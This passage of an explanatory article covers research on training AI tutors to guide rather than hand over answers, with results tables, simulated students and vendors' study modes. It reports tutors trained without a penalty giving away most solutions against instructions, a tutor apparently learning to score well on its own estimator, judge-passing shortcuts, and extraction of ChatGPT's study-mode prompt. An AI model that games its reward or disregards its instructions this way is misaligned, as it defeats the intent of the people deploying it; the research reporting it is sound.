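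A penalty of 0 would suit the cook. The tutor also received a reward of 0.1 for ending a conversation before the 16-turn limit, which discouraged it from prolonging the conversation.

### What the penalty changed

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a judge from a different family of models to detect when a tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which it gave the solution away |
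|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Penalty of 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to act as a tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away nine solutions in ten, against its instructions. The student's solve rate rose to roughly 60 percent, not far below the tutor's own, as one would expect if the student was mostly copying.

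A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of this, cutting the share of solutions given away by 64 points while reducing the student's gain by only 5. Raising the penalty to 1.5 cut the share by another 20 points but reduced the gain by another 10, so the student lost about six times as much for each point cut from the share.

The figures don't change smoothly, since the tutor with a penalty of 1 gave away more than the one with 0.75. This is probably due to chance differences between training runs, so a developer has to test a tutor instead of relying on the penalty to produce a particular result.

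Even with the largest penalty, the trained tutor gave away far fewer solutions than the untrained one, and the student gained almost twice as much. But withholding solutions wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers rewarded a tutor for passing the checks but not for the student's success, it gave away just 3.4 percent of solutions, and the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also wanted the tutor to remain good at maths. A version trained with a stricter kind of penalty scored within 2 points of the original model on one test of general knowledge and two of maths. But a model trained to imitate good tutoring conversations lost 7 and 9 points on the maths tests.

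But on a separate benchmark for tutors, problem-solving accuracy fell from 87 to 79 percent with a penalty of 0.75, which the researchers single out as balanced, and to 83 percent with a penalty of 1.25. The tutor may have become slightly worse at maths, or it may sometimes have withheld answers that the test required, and either problem would matter in a general assistant.

### Rewarding the next reply

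Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, look only one reply ahead. They began with conversations about maths word problems in which people had played the tutor and GPT-3.5 the student. For each turn, they collected four possible tutor messages, one from the person and three from models, and scored them with a weight, *w*:

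score = *w* × chance that the student's next reply is correct + (1 − *w*) × quality

One model estimates the chance that a student will reply correctly to a tutor's message. GPT-4o rates the message's quality, using criteria that include giving useful hints and withholding the final answer. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

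The estimated chance that a student would reply correctly was 65 percent after the trained tutor's messages, 49 percent after GPT-4o's and 45 percent after the human tutors'. GPT-4o rated the quality of the trained tutor's messages at 9.37 out of 10 and its own at 9.40.

In one example, a student confuses income with profit in a problem where Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o works out that she makes $5 on each half dozen and tells the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asks only what 50 divided by 2 is. The student's estimated chance of answering correctly is 84 percent with the trained tutor's message and 59 percent with GPT-4o's. Both messages got full marks for quality, so the trained tutor's scores 0.92 overall and GPT-4o's about 0.80.

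The trained tutor gives away less than GPT-4o, but it also demands less of the student. Scarlatos and colleagues found that it raised its score mainly by setting easier, more concrete tasks. Halving 50, for example, is a sensible first step for a student who has mixed up dozens and half dozens, but the student can do it without knowing what the result is for. The researchers regard the easier tasks as a strength and say that most of them took more than simple arithmetic.

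The evidence that students would benefit is thin. The 65 percent comes from the same model that estimated correct replies during training, so the tutor may partly have learned to score well on that model's estimates. Two volunteers ranked the trained tutor's messages above the others, but their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

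Their approach plausibly assumes that a tutor's choice of strategy matters. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) found that a tutor's strategy was highly indicative of how students did in two collections of maths conversations. But this may partly be because tutors choose easier strategies for students who are already struggling.

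### Hints that do all the work

A reward for the whole conversation is harder to earn with easy questions, because the student still has to solve the problem at the end. It isn't immune, however. Suppose a tutor asks the pupil three questions about 5/6 minus 1/3:

- How many sixths make 1/3?
- What is 5 minus 2?
- What is 3/6 in its simplest form?

The pupil can answer all three questions and arrive at 1/2 without having to decide that the fractions need a common denominator. The conversation could still pass every check and earn the full reward. On the next day's test, the pupil will have to solve 3/4 minus 1/6 without being told to use twelfths.

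Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with a low penalty took shortcuts by asking the student for sums, such as 2 + 3, that were parts of the answer. Their judge is supposed to reject a tutor that does the key steps without involving the student, but asking for these sums does involve the student in a sense.

The line between guiding a student and giving the answer is hard to draw even for people. The researchers' example of good guidance, from the tutor with a penalty of 0.75, uses a problem about a student who pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. The task is to find what the student should have got. The tutor has the simulated student work out that 9 squared is 81, then says that 81 would have been the correct answer. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away and asks for the answer. The simulated student repeats 81, and the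 tutor congratulates it on figuring this out alone.

The answer is also wrong, because pressing the squaring key after entering 81 gives 6,561. In the researchers' example of bad tutoring, the model DeepSeek-V3 does all the work on the same problem but gets the right answer. The solve rate would at least penalise the wrong answer during training. But if the researchers could mistake this conversation for guidance, a judge model could too.

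### What simulated students leave out

The student in this experiment is a model that doesn't learn in the usual sense, because talking to the tutor doesn't change it. It answers the same problem it has just discussed, with the conversation still available. The solve rate therefore measures how often the conversation contains enough to reach the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would take a later test of whether students can apply what they learned.

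Giving the simulated student a new problem would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. A conversation that contained only "1/2" wouldn't help the student solve 3/4 minus 1/6, so the tutor would no longer be rewarded for just stating answers. A full worked solution would help, because a language model can follow its method line by line. But many of the Turkish pupils with the plain chat seem to have copied solutions without reading them. A simulated student that always reads everything gives the tutor no reason to avoid full solutions, so the penalty has to make up for this difference from real pupils.

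The simulated student is also unusually willing. Its instructions are to let the teacher guide it and to collaborate because there will be a test. A tutor trained with it gets no practice with students like the Tennessee pupil who saw no point in doing a problem already marked wrong, so it can't learn what to do when a hint makes someone give up. The researchers used only one student model and recommend caution and proper testing before anyone uses the tutor with real students.

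### Letting the teacher decide

Even a perfect tutor would annoy the cook if it withheld every answer. Google's LearnLM team therefore trained a model to tutor in whatever way a teacher or developer specifies. The team explains in *LearnLM* (2024) that they couldn't settle on one definition of good tutoring because it differs so much between ages, subjects and cultures.

Each of the team's example conversations begins with an instruction that describes the teaching that follows. An instruction might forbid revealing the answer, or tell the tutor to change topic after three correct replies. The team also had people compare responses by how well each one followed the instruction, trained a reward model on these choices, and used it to train the tutor. The instructions needed to be specific, because a model given vague ones learned to ignore them.

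Google mixed these conversations into Gemini's ordinary training so the model could learn to hold back the answer when instructed to, and answer directly otherwise, without forgetting its other skills. Instructions from a teacher or developer take precedence over what a student types later, so a student who demands the answer isn't supposed to be able to override them.

To test the result, experienced tutors played learners in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the conversations. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 percent, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 percent and to the version of Gemini it was based on by 13 percent. These percentages measure how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM on average, using a seven-point scale, not how often they preferred it. The experts already knew the material, so they could judge the teaching but not show whether anyone learned from it.

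Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested a later version, LearnLM 2.0 Flash. It gave away only 0.9 percent of solutions, but the simulated student's solve rate rose by just 4.3 points, and they suggest the model may be too strict for students who need more direct help. Classroom results may differ, since Gemini also rarely gave direct solutions in the Sierra Leone trial, and the lessons that used it still had better results than ordinary ones. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a penalty based on simulated solve rates alone.

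### Modes a learner can switch off

Companies mostly let users decide when they want a tutor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered the general public a learning mode within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2025.

ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it ran on written instructions that the company drafted with teachers and other experts. The software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print what appear to be those instructions by asking for them. OpenAI said it used written instructions because it could change them quickly in response to student feedback, even though this led to some inconsistent behaviour. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

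If a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT's study mode replies that working it out is a better way to learn, Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports. But the student can turn the mode off mid-conversation and ask again. Turning it off on a computer takes one press of the backspace key, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, which also warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer anyway.

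Gemini's Guided Learning is a similar switch in the message box, but Google built it on LearnLM. The news site ForkLog quotes Google's Maureen Heymans as concluding that better prompts alone weren't enough to make a good learning tool. Guided Learning is no harder to leave, and McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that students can easily switch back to ordinary answers.

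Anthropic first offered Claude's learning mode to universities in April 2025. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes it as guiding discovery through questions and focusing on principles instead of solutions. In August, Anthropic added it to the styles menu for all users, who can turn it off at any time, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic expands Claude AI learning mode availability* (2025). The news aggregator Particle.news reports that learning mode also works through written instructions.

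Instructions take fewer resources than training and are easier to revise, but how well they work depends on the model. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave away 35 percent of solutions despite instructions to act as a tutor. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Training can also make a model stop following an instruction, as it did for the tutor trained without a penalty.

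Guided Learning has the best evidence of the three modes, because the Sierra Leone trial used it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like study mode, but gives no figures. There seem to be no published results on whether people learn more with Claude's mode.

Being able to leave easily helps adults because it avoids most of the objection that a tutor is paternalistic. But a pupil who wants to finish the homework before dinner can leave just as easily, and the Turkish pupils' poor sense of how much they had learned suggests that some won't know what they are giving up. Schools and parents can make leaving harder. Administrators of some ChatGPT workspaces for education can require study mode, and parents can set "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Study hours don't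 cover existing conversations, so a pupil could go back to an old one.

### Guessing who wants to learn

Study mode helps only people who think to turn it on. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which can suggest study mode without being asked. ChatGPT places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. When a teenager seems to be trying to take a shortcut on an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" redirects them to study mode.

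OpenAI hasn't explained in its announcement how the system recognises a shortcut or how often it is wrong. A pasted worksheet is a fairly clear sign, but a teenager might ask "What is 5/6 minus 1/3?" either for homework or to measure ingredients for a recipe. If the system mistook the recipe question for homework, the teenager would get a maths lesson instead of the answer, at least until they explained.

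Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, praised study mode when it came out but was more cautious about the reminders. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated teenager could get past a reminder in the same chat, or get the answer in another mode or without logging in. They also object that the new tools sometimes leave young people to choose between getting the answer and learning step by step.

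That choice has some merit. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT asks a teenager how they want to approach an algebra problem before guiding them. The teenage cook can answer this kind of question in a word. The question works less well for a pupil who picks the answer because it's quicker and doesn't expect to do worse on the test as a result.

Using age as a clue also misses many adult learners. A forty-year-old who pastes in practice questions for a nursing exam may need hints as much as any teenager, but the homework reminders are part of the version for under-18s. Unless she turns on study mode, ChatGPT can only use her messages to judge whether she needs hints.
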